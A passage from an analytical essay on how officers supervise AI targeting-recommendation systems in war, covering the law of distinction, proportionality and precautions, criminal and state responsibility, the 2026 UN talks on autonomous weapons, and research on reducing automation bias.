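So far the wrong objective has led to strikes on the wrong people or to excessive civilian deaths. Israeli legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that AI could cause far more destruction even if every strike were lawful.

Their argument starts from the fact that the law of war generally permits but does not require attacks on enemy fighters. Soldiers sometimes spare a lawful target out of compassion, because their leaders hope for reconciliation after the war, or for no clear reason. Armies also lack the time and staff to find every target. Actual destruction (the operational "floor") therefore usually stays well below the legal maximum (the "ceiling").

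Shany and Shereshevsky first applied this to autonomous weapons. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it found would turn a permission into something like an order, and would never hold back more than the law requires. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they argue that this counts against such weapons even if they follow the law better than people do. They also think dignity requires some possibility that the attacker will choose not to kill. A shorter essay, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, adds two qualifications. Designers might one day build weapons that sometimes hold back, though a machine that imitated human mercy might also imitate human hatred. And if autonomous weapons reduced suffering enough by following the law more closely, that benefit could outweigh the objection.

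The essay concludes that these arguments generally do not extend to decision-support systems, because the operator can still decline to strike. In 2026, however, Shereshevsky described the pace at which such systems produce targets as a more profound risk than automation bias. The two positions are compatible, because an operator's freedom to spare one person does not limit how many are killed overall. In the earlier example, AI raised the number of approved strikes from 90 a year to about 9,000. If each strike lawfully killed two civilians, civilian deaths would rise from 180 a year to about 18,000, and a lawyer who reviewed the strikes one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

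Shereshevsky discusses two ways to tighten the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Under the first, an AI-assisted strike would be presumed illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit. The second would prohibit AI-assisted strikes that harm civilians unless the target is of high value.

Both have problems, some of which Shereshevsky acknowledges. States would have to agree on what counts as high value. A fixed limit might encourage the defending side to put more of its fighters among civilians, since enough bystanders would make a strike illegal. Armies can also come to treat a maximum as an allowance. In Gaza, the officers said, the army saved time by applying its limits of 15 or 20 to all junior militants without weighing each case. Special rules for AI-assisted strikes would also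 give armies a reason to understate the machine's part in finding a target, and could discourage them from using a system that identified targets more accurately than people do.

The largest uncertainty is what armies would do without these systems. Shereshevsky asks whether a state fighting a deeply hated enemy in a city would destroy much less without them, or would attack as many targets as its staff could find. The reported cabinet exchange could support either answer. Ben Daniel takes it as evidence that a shortage of targets held the army back until AI ended the shortage. But a leader who says he does not care about targets might have ordered the bombing anyway, with even less regard for who was in the buildings. One of Abraham's sources found strikes on junior militants more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for "deterrence", which needed no list of people.

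Practical limits can restrain an army even when moral ones have weakened. Officers said that the army used cheap unguided bombs on junior militants and avoided striking them in high-rise buildings, where it would have needed a more expensive weapon. The army's reluctance to spend more thus spared some families that the casualty limits might not have protected. AI weakens restraint most where the difficulty of finding targets was the main limit on strikes, and less where bombs or aircraft are also scarce.

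### Who can notice a wrong objective?

Operators are most likely to notice a wrong objective when it is the command's, because commanders have to tell them what they want. Abraham's sources noticed the shouting, the changing limits and the lower scores on slow days. One said the policy was so permissive that saying every target was connected to Hamas had lost all meaning. Yet they mostly carried on, at least until they spoke to a journalist. An operator who notices also needs the authority to refuse and some reason to think refusing will help. An officer named C. said that when an attack did not go ahead, people moved straight to the next target, with another 36,000 waiting.

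A machine's wrong objective is harder to see because each recommendation may look sensible. If a system mostly recommends easy, unimportant targets, an analyst who checks ten of them will find ten real militants but won't see the more important ones it left out. Someone would have to compare many recommendations with what the command had wanted, or compare casualty estimates with actual deaths. In Gaza, according to Abraham, software miscounted the civilians in each house, and some strikes hit homes after the target had left. An operator who never reviewed past strikes would not have learned of either problem.

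People probably find their own motives hardest to judge. A vengeful operator may see a low threshold for striking a dangerous enemy as common sense. The officer who added 1,200 targets said it made sense to him at the time and seemed a serious decision only in retrospect. A rough test is whether the same evidence would justify the strike if the house were in the operator's own country, but an angry person is unlikely to try it.

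Noticing the wrong objective makes no difference if the operator shares it. Abraham and Szor describe an officer who knew in hundreds of cases that families were at home, heard them talking or praying, and still cleared the strikes that killed them. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." More information about the machine or the target would not have stopped him, because he already knew the families were there. The directors deliberately left their witnesses' motives out of the film, so it is unclear whether he wanted the destruction, accepted it because he was ordered to, or came to want it because everyone around him did. His motive may matter to his criminal responsibility.

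An operator's skill can make a wrong objective more dangerous if the operator shares it. An operator who is good at finding a machine's errors will correct those that let enemies escape and leave those that add targets. A second reviewer from the same unit, under the same pressure, is likely to do the same. In Gaza, Abraham's sources said that the mass targeting of junior militants in their homes eventually stopped. They credited American pressure, a shortage of bombs and the damage or destruction already done to most of the homes, and none of them credited the officers who approved the strikes.

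## What does the law require of the person who supervises?

No treaty in force deals specifically with people who supervise military AI, but international humanitarian law governs attacks however the target was identified. An officer who approves a strike that a machine recommended therefore has the same duties as one who acts on a scout's report. Most of those duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined.

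### The binding minimum

The rule of *distinction* (Articles 48, 51 and 52) allows forces to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage at the time, so its use ten years ago is not enough. When in doubt, officers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school, home or place of worship has no military use.

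*Proportionality* (Article 51) prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the test concerns what the attacker expected, the number of people a strike actually kills does not determine whether it was lawful.

The most important rule for supervision is the duty to take feasible precautions (Article 57). Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. An operator in the loop makes such a decision with every approval. If it becomes apparent that a target is not military, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. The article does not specify that person's rank, so this duty is best understood as applying to anyone with the power to stop the attack, including an operator on the loop. States have not always wanted junior personnel to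 carry such duties. Switzerland originally accepted the duties of planners and deciders only for officers who commanded a battalion or larger unit, but dropped that limit in 2005.

When Britain joined the Protocol, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, considering all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. What an operator can feasibly check therefore depends on the time, staff and data available, which the command mostly decides.

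The United States, Israel, Iran, Türkiye, India and Pakistan have not joined the Protocol. Customary law, the general practices that states accept as legally binding, still obliges them to respect distinction and proportionality and to take feasible precautions. States disagree about details, such as how much doubt protects a target. Britain, a party to the Protocol, presumes civilian status only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but in 2023 it revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

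Before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare, states that are party to Additional Protocol I must also determine, under Article 36, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree on whether customary law requires this of other states. The United States, which is not a party, has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Lawyers also disagree on whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". If it is, a sensible review would examine how people use it as well as how accurate it is, because a system may be safe only when operators check its output.

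### The reasonable commander

Courts judge these decisions by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. The classic case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have concluded, from what he knew, that the destruction was urgently necessary. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more demanding test in the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

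An officer who honestly believes whatever the screen shows might satisfy a test that requires only honest belief. Under the Galić test, the officer must also have made reasonable use of other information, such as a recent satellite image in the same file.

The standard allows for the situation but not for temperament. A crew with one minute to decide and no link to the wider air picture has to act only as a reasonable crew would in the same position. An officer who panics unusually easily, or who wants revenge, gets no extra allowance. Fear therefore matters mostly because of what causes it. An incoming missile, for example, leaves less time for checking, whether or not the officer is afraid.

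Fatigue is harder to classify. It seems like part of the situation, since any officer would be tired after twelve hours of watching a screen. But an exhausted officer can often ask to be relieved or postpone a strike on a fixed target, and a commander can plan shorter shifts. International courts have given little guidance on this. The most defensible view is that fatigue excuses little when there was a feasible way to avoid deciding while tired, and that whoever drew up the roster may then share the fault.

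Mental condition can matter more when a court decides what crime someone committed. In 2011 a British marine, Alexander Blackman, shot a wounded Taliban prisoner in Afghanistan. A court martial convicted him of murder, but in 2017 an appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter because he had been suffering from an adjustment disorder, a psychiatric reaction to stress. The killing was unlawful either way. Ordinary anger or tiredness would not have reduced the conviction, although a court may consider them when it sets a sentence.

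The standard also leaves operators a lot of room to differ. Reasonable commanders can disagree about a borderline target, so operator A, who rejects advice readily, and operator B, who accepts more of it, might both be acting lawfully. An officer who wrongly approves a strike may have violated the law, but one who wrongly rejects a lawful target usually has not, because the law of war permits attacks without requiring them. Military superiors may still object to the rejection.

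### Approving a wrong recommendation in seconds

Suppose an officer approves a machine's recommendation within ten seconds and the target turns out to be civilian. The law sets no minimum review time, so speed alone does not determine whether the officer broke it. That depends on which checks were feasible, whether someone had already made them, and what the officer knew about the machine.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had only about a minute to decide. If the aircraft had been civilian, a court could still have found their decision reasonable. The case would be stronger against whoever chose the broad classification criteria or deployed the battery without all of its communications equipment.

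An officer who approves a strike on a fixed building has much less excuse for haste. The officer does not have to repeat the whole investigation, since no army could work if officers had to redo all their colleagues' work. Approval in ten seconds may be lawful if analysts have recently verified the target and the officer has good reason to trust their work. It is hard to defend if recent images are available and the officer knows that nobody has compared the file with them. The public does not know who had this information at Minab, so it is impossible to say which individuals, if any, failed to take feasible precautions. The presumption about schools would have bound an analyst who had seen the playground, but it would not have helped an officer whose file did not indicate that the building was a school.

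Officers who reportedly used Lavender in Gaza said they knew that about 10% of its targets were wrong. The law sets no percentage at which doubt begins. The rule cannot require certainty, because wartime intelligence can always be wrong, but it is hard to describe a known one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong person as no doubt at all. The duty to verify is clearer, because even if 90% confidence were enough to attack, an officer would still have to make any feasible check that could expose the error. The officers said they checked by listening for a man's voice, which could not reveal that a militant had given his phone to his brother. The Israeli army denies this account and says that analysts verify each target independently.

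A procedure that allows only 20 seconds for review is evidence of what was feasible for the officer who followed it, but it does not automatically protect that officer from liability. The command could have allowed more time, and its own duty to take precautions applies to that choice. An order to commit a war crime excuses a subordinate only in narrow circumstances, and not when the order is manifestly unlawful.

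### Who answers for the error?

Failing to take feasible precautions violates the law of war but is not by itself a war crime. Criminal liability depends on what the person intended or knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An officer who sincerely believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack civilians, however careless the belief. The court has interpreted knowledge of a consequence to mean virtual certainty that it will follow.

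The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower threshold. In Galić it held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one, in which the attacker accepts the risk without being certain of the result, but not a negligent one. The prosecution also had to prove that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant, so the presumption of civilian status did not by itself prove a crime.

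These rules are hard to apply to large target lists. If each target has a 10% chance of being a civilian, an officer who approves one strike is far from certain that it will hit a civilian. Over 100 such strikes, the chance of hitting at least one civilian is about 99.997% if the errors are independent. A commander who approves the whole list is therefore practically certain that some of the targets will be civilians, without knowing which. A prosecutor could argue that this near-certainty counts as knowledge. The defence could reply that the commander meant to attack only militants and that the crime concerns the object of each attack. No international court has decided this question for an AI-generated list.

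Superiors can be liable in two ways. Someone who orders or plans a criminal attack is directly responsible for it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is also liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. An operator's honest mistake is not one, and a machine cannot commit a crime. A commander who demands a decision every few seconds, making honest mistakes likely, might therefore escape command responsibility, but might still be charged with planning a reckless attack.

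The state's responsibility doesn't depend on these states of mind. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even against orders, and if it breaches the law it owes compensation whether or not anyone goes to prison. But enforcing this is difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and states generally have immunity in one another's courts. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States there, and the two settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

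National military law can punish carelessness that international criminal law does not. The United States and Britain can both punish service members who perform their duties negligently. After US forces struck a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, saying they had not known what they were attacking.

### Does a responsibility gap remain?

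In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully predict or control what they do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He wrote that if a weapon chooses its own targets, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for its choice, and pointless to blame the machine.

This argument is weak in its original form for decision-support systems, because a person still decides to attack and has a duty to verify the target. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon also makes a decision, and may be at fault for using it where its effects were unpredictable. The state remains responsible in both cases. It is also not unusual for a wartime mistake to kill civilians without anyone committing a crime, even when no learning machine is involved. The crews of the *Vincennes* and the aircraft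 in Afghanistan, for example, faced no criminal charges.

A narrower gap remains, because criminal law depends on finding a guilty state of mind in one person and is poorly suited to faults spread across many. Suppose that an analyst knows a database is out of date, a contractor knows how often the software repeats the database's errors, and an officer knows only that the software recommends a building as a target. Together they know enough to make the attack reckless, but none of them does alone. Staffs could divide knowledge this way before AI, but software adds more people to the chain, many of them outside the armed forces, and can make it harder to reconstruct what anyone saw.

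Lowering the standard of intent for operators would close some of the gap, but it would concentrate punishment on the people with the least control over the system. In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a system of "war torts" as an alternative, under which states would pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove a crime. This would give states a financial reason to improve the whole chain. But states would have to consent to the system, and those that use such weapons most have the least reason to agree.

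### Rules that ask more of operators

No binding law explicitly requires anyone to guard against automation bias. The documents that mention it or describe good supervision in more detail are mostly political commitments or internal rules.

The clearest commitment is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The clause covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it is especially relevant to targeting staffs. But the declaration is not legally binding, and training alone would do little to help an officer who has 20 seconds per target.

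UN negotiators have also considered the problem in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Under the group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states would prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible, give operators understandable interfaces and train them in each system's limits. A person would have to assess the legal obligations, and states would limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The draft says that states "should" take most of these measures.

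In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems is binding within the department but creates no international obligation. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". People who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive also requires training and clear controls for switching a system on and off. It does not define an appropriate level of judgement, so the level can vary between missile defence and a planned strike. However, this gives an operator little help in a dispute over whether ten seconds of review was enough.

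The directive also does not address decision-support systems that are not part of a weapon. It covers functions inside a semi-autonomous weapon that point out targets to an operator. Maven is separate software that can supply targets for many weapons. An officer could use it to choose a building and then strike with an ordinary guided missile, and the directive would not require any particular check on the recommendation. The general law of war and the Pentagon's targeting procedures would still apply.

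British policy covers AI in defence more broadly. The defence ministry's principles, published in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), require the people involved to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and human responsibility to be clear. Ministry staff have had an internal directive on applying the principles, JSP 936, since 2024. Britain also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO members adopted similar principles in 2021, which call for appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. NATO's principle on "bias mitigation" concerns bias in AI applications and their data, not automation bias.

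The European Union's AI Act is the most specific legal text on automation bias, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as targeting software. It requires providers of high-risk civilian systems, which can include recruitment software, to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

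### What changed in 2026?

The expert group met from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March the chair, Robert in den Bosch, expected states to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty. The group still adopted a final report by consensus on its last night.

The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without intervention by a person operating it. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the designer's purpose is irrelevant. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify even with an attentive crew, because it can fire without them. The chair also says that a weapon may fall outside the definition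 if personnel have picked out the particular enemy formation it attacks, but not if they have only set a category of targets and left the system to find examples.

Software that only recommends targets to an officer seems to fall outside the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, though the boundary is uncertain. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition could extend to loosely connected sensors and analytical tools because they can feed into an autonomous attack. States might then have to review such tools under Article 36. Sari doubts whether the negotiators intended this.

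The report is less demanding of states than the drafts were. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. The automation-bias clause is not among the deletions it lists, but this does not prove that the clause survived. A Washington Post investigation, citing anonymous sources, gives more detail about the last 15 hours of negotiations. According to Yu's summary of the investigation, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), American and Russian diplomats led the rewriting behind closed doors, and a requirement for human review before attacks on AI-selected targets was removed.

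Human Rights Watch says the report still affirms the need for human control and judgement. Both accounts can be true if the report kept the general principle but dropped the specific step. The wording may also have weakened. The December draft referred to "human judgement and control", but Türkiye's delegate, describing the text just before its adoption, spoke of "control and human judgment", which makes it less clear that the control has to be human.

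Türkiye also stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations. It said that "must" only restates duties each state already has, and that references to control do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of an operation. Other states may read the text more strictly, but a report adopted on such understandings is a weak basis for giving operators new duties.

The next decision, whether to negotiate a treaty, fell to the CCW's review conference in November. Members work by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft proposed only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".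 Russia reportedly objected to that as well. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument. States will then decide whether it should be binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, says Russia or the United States can veto binding rules at the end of the process. An operator's legal duties therefore did not change between January and December 2026.

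US policy is also under revision. The Pentagon's deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September, but Yu reports that the new version was still unreleased in late September. The Post noted that the 2023 directive contains provisions similar to those that American diplomats helped to remove in Geneva. The Pentagon may still keep them, because a government can accept a rule for its own forces while refusing to make it international law. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) writes in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is meant to bring together and improve military drone operations. This reorganisation does not change what the law of war requires of the people who carry out those operations.

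### Would a new treaty improve supervision?

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 (named after the rule on weapons reviews) popularised from 2013. Definitions vary, but most would require more than pressing a button: a person must understand the system and the setting, have enough time and information to make a judgement, and be able to intervene. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues that automation bias threatens this kind of control. The experiments support the concern in principle, since a person who is present, trained and authorised to refuse can still miss the machine's mistakes. No treaty yet requires meaningful human control, and the phrase does not specify how many errors an operator may miss before control stops being meaningful.

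In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) went beyond a general standard and called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, may carry troops in the morning and be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. These limits would spare operators from having to make some of the hardest judgements under pressure.

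Russia argues that no new prohibitions are needed. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate says that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that such weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Türkiye opposes using the expert group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. At the preparatory meeting, Britain and China welcome the report and call for a new mandate that others could accept, while Austria says that another round of discussion without negotiations would solve nothing.

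There are serious arguments for relying on existing law. Article 57 already forbids an officer to approve targets without making feasible checks, whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. It also adapts to circumstances, whereas a fixed rule on decision times might be too strict for missile defence and too lax for a planned strike. A new treaty may not change the behaviour of an army that ignores its present duties, and the states that most need restraining can refuse to join.

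The word "feasible" weakens this case because it leaves so much to the states whose conduct is in question. A government can give its officers too few analysts and too little time, then defend each hurried approval as the best they could manage. More specific duties, such as limits on the pace of approvals or a requirement to record what the operator checked, would make that defence harder. States can adopt such rules without a treaty, but a treaty would make it harder for a command to abandon them when it wants more targets.

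Support for a treaty is broad. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW members, about 55% of the membership. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The second category is wider, so the difference does not show that 22 states changed their minds. A majority could take the issue to another forum, as states did with landmines in the 1990s, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

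Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could miss much of the problem, because Lavender, Gospel and Maven recommend targets to people, and an officer who approves every recommendation still formally counts as a human who selected the target. Unless the treaty also covered decision-support systems, armies could comply with it while their officers continued to approve strikes within seconds. The existing duty to verify targets applies even when officers use these systems, so it matters more for supervision than anything being discussed in Geneva.

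| Rule | Legal force in December 2026 | Demand on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions (Additional Protocol I) | Binding on members; custom binds other states to the core rules | Make feasible checks, treat doubtful cases as civilian, refuse attacks with excessive civilian harm, and stop an attack if the target proves unlawful |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Binding on members; disputed for others | None directly; the state must review new weapons |
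| War crimes (Rome Statute) | Binding where the ICC has jurisdiction | Do not intentionally attack civilians or knowingly cause clearly excessive harm |
| Command responsibility | Binding through treaties and custom | Superiors must take reasonable steps to prevent and punish subordinates' crimes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Internal US rule; update ordered in June 2026 and unreleased in late September | Use appropriate judgement and care with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; no specific duty for separate decision-support software |
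| British defence AI policy | Internal policy and directive | Understand the system and its outputs well enough for the role, with clear human responsibility |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Use appropriate judgement and care |
| Political Declaration | Political commitment | Complete training that includes the risk of automation bias |
| UN expert group's draft of December 2025 | None; superseded | Understand the weapon's limits; states should train operators and reduce automation bias |
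| UN expert group's report of September 2026 | None; it informs the drafting in 2027 and 2028 | Exercise control and judgement as needed to comply with humanitarian law |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, but exempts exclusively military systems | For high-risk civilian systems, stay aware of automation bias |

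## Which practices make supervision less dependent on who is supervising?

A practice can improve supervision on average and still leave the result just as dependent on the operator. In the earlier example, operator A caught 80 of every 100 errors and operator B caught 40. If a training course helped each of them catch 10 more, A would still catch 40 more than B. If it helped A catch 15 more and B only 5, the gap would grow to 50. Most experiments report only the average improvement, so they rarely show whether a practice narrows the gap between operators.

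Selecting operators by personality is unlikely to make supervision consistent, because personality predicts performance only weakly. Armed forces therefore have to change how operators train, what they see on the screen, how much they have to do and who checks their work.

### Training with deliberate errors

An instructor can tell trainees that a machine makes mistakes or let them experience some. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of them, it also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

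When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in practice. By the second miss the groups were about equal, since everyone had seen the aid fail. But practice with misses did not help when the aid made a wrong diagnosis, which about 74% of students followed, with little difference between the groups. People seem to learn to check the function they have seen fail, so a missile-defence crew would need practice with false alarms, missed threats and wrong identifications.

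*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) tested with 88 students whether practice with an aid's wrong diagnoses helps people reject later ones. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, about 20% of those who had never seen it fail followed the advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. Only 11 people followed the wrong advice, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Five of them had opened all the data they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Most of these five seem to have looked at the data without taking it in, a problem that more checking would not fix.

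Deliberate errors can also make trainees too distrustful. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment with 577 people, that participants used an AI less after seeing it make more errors. That is sensible if the errors are typical, but an instructor who adds extra errors may lead trainees to underrate a good system. Instructors should tell trainees how common errors are in practice, and score them on the good advice they reject as well as the errors they catch.

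Another approach is to teach people when a system tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), such lessons improved people's predictions of a language model's mistakes in 10 subjects but worsened them in 4. General knowledge of AI is not enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

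*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential 2010 review, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The two experiments are compatible with this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some trained students still followed wrong advice.

Airlines routinely train pilots with simulated failures, but military practice has varied. According to Kahn and colleagues, critics said that the Army's air-defence training consisted of rote drills and did not exercise judgement. A 1991 Navy manual warned Aegis crews that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft could malfunction, but it also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct reply and time was short. Crews could learn from this to doubt the equipment and still be too ready to fire. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024) recommends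 using prototype AI in exercises, so that soldiers learn how it behaves through repeated use.

The cadet study described earlier did not test a course, so the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* goes further than the evidence. Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests training could be effective, but that the cadets' preparation is probably not typical of the military.

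### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. Designers can counter this by making users record their own judgement before the advice appears, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three methods in an online experiment. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it with an explanation, and 48% of the time if they faced one of the forcing methods. None of the three methods was significantly better than the others, and forcing did not reduce overall accuracy.

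Forcing did not undo all the harm, however. On the pictures the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% with forcing, and 8% with only an explanation.

Forcing may also help some operators more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found that it had a larger average benefit for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, forcing helped people high and low in this trait by similar amounts. But only those high in it became significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an army that chose an interface based on its operators' preferences might get one that reduces over-reliance less.

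*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. The same paper cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A targeting officer might therefore find a recent satellite image beside the recommendation more useful than a paragraph of reasons. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions that prompted reflection made people more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice.

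The operator's first judgement should stay hidden from the machine. *From Tool to Teammate* examined 58 cases in which clinicians and an AI each proposed diagnoses. When the AI saw the clinician's three diagnoses first, it gave all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered without seeing them. An officer who enters "hostile" and then sees the system agree could mistake a repetition of their own judgement for independent confirmation.

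Recording a judgement first is practical for planned strikes, but it takes time that a missile-defence crew may not have. Researchers recommend this practice for military AI, but it is not an established procedure there.

### A second reviewer

Second review is already common in the military. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. As the *Gettysburg* and *Vincennes* cases show, extra people do not always stop a mistake, partly because they share the same information and expectations.

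Knowing that a machine gave the first opinion may help a reviewer stay sceptical. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human second reader judged mammograms after a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms. The officers who read the report on the Chinese ship seem to have had no such chance to be sceptical.

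Armies can also reserve second reviewers for the cases that need them most. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which an AI's risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. This approach detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so better use of second readers does not explain the whole improvement.

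Copying this method in targeting would be risky if targets were chosen for a second look based on the machine's confidence. A system relying on an old database could label a school a barracks with very high confidence. The age of the intelligence and the number of civilians at risk would be safer criteria.

### Limits on pace, shifts and systems

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system is usually reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. Another review, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, says people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. In the quiet drone experiment described earlier, accuracy with the less reliable aid began to fall after about 45 minutes.

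Armed forces limit how long aircrew can be on duty, and civil aviation has stricter rules for some monitoring jobs. British air traffic controllers, for example, have long had to take a 30-minute break after at most two hours. Limits on how many targets an officer may approve in an hour are mostly recommendations. They make most sense for fixed targets, because a missile-defence crew cannot choose how many missiles arrive.

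Robotics researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise:

number of vehicles = (time a vehicle can work alone / time it then needs from the operator) + 1

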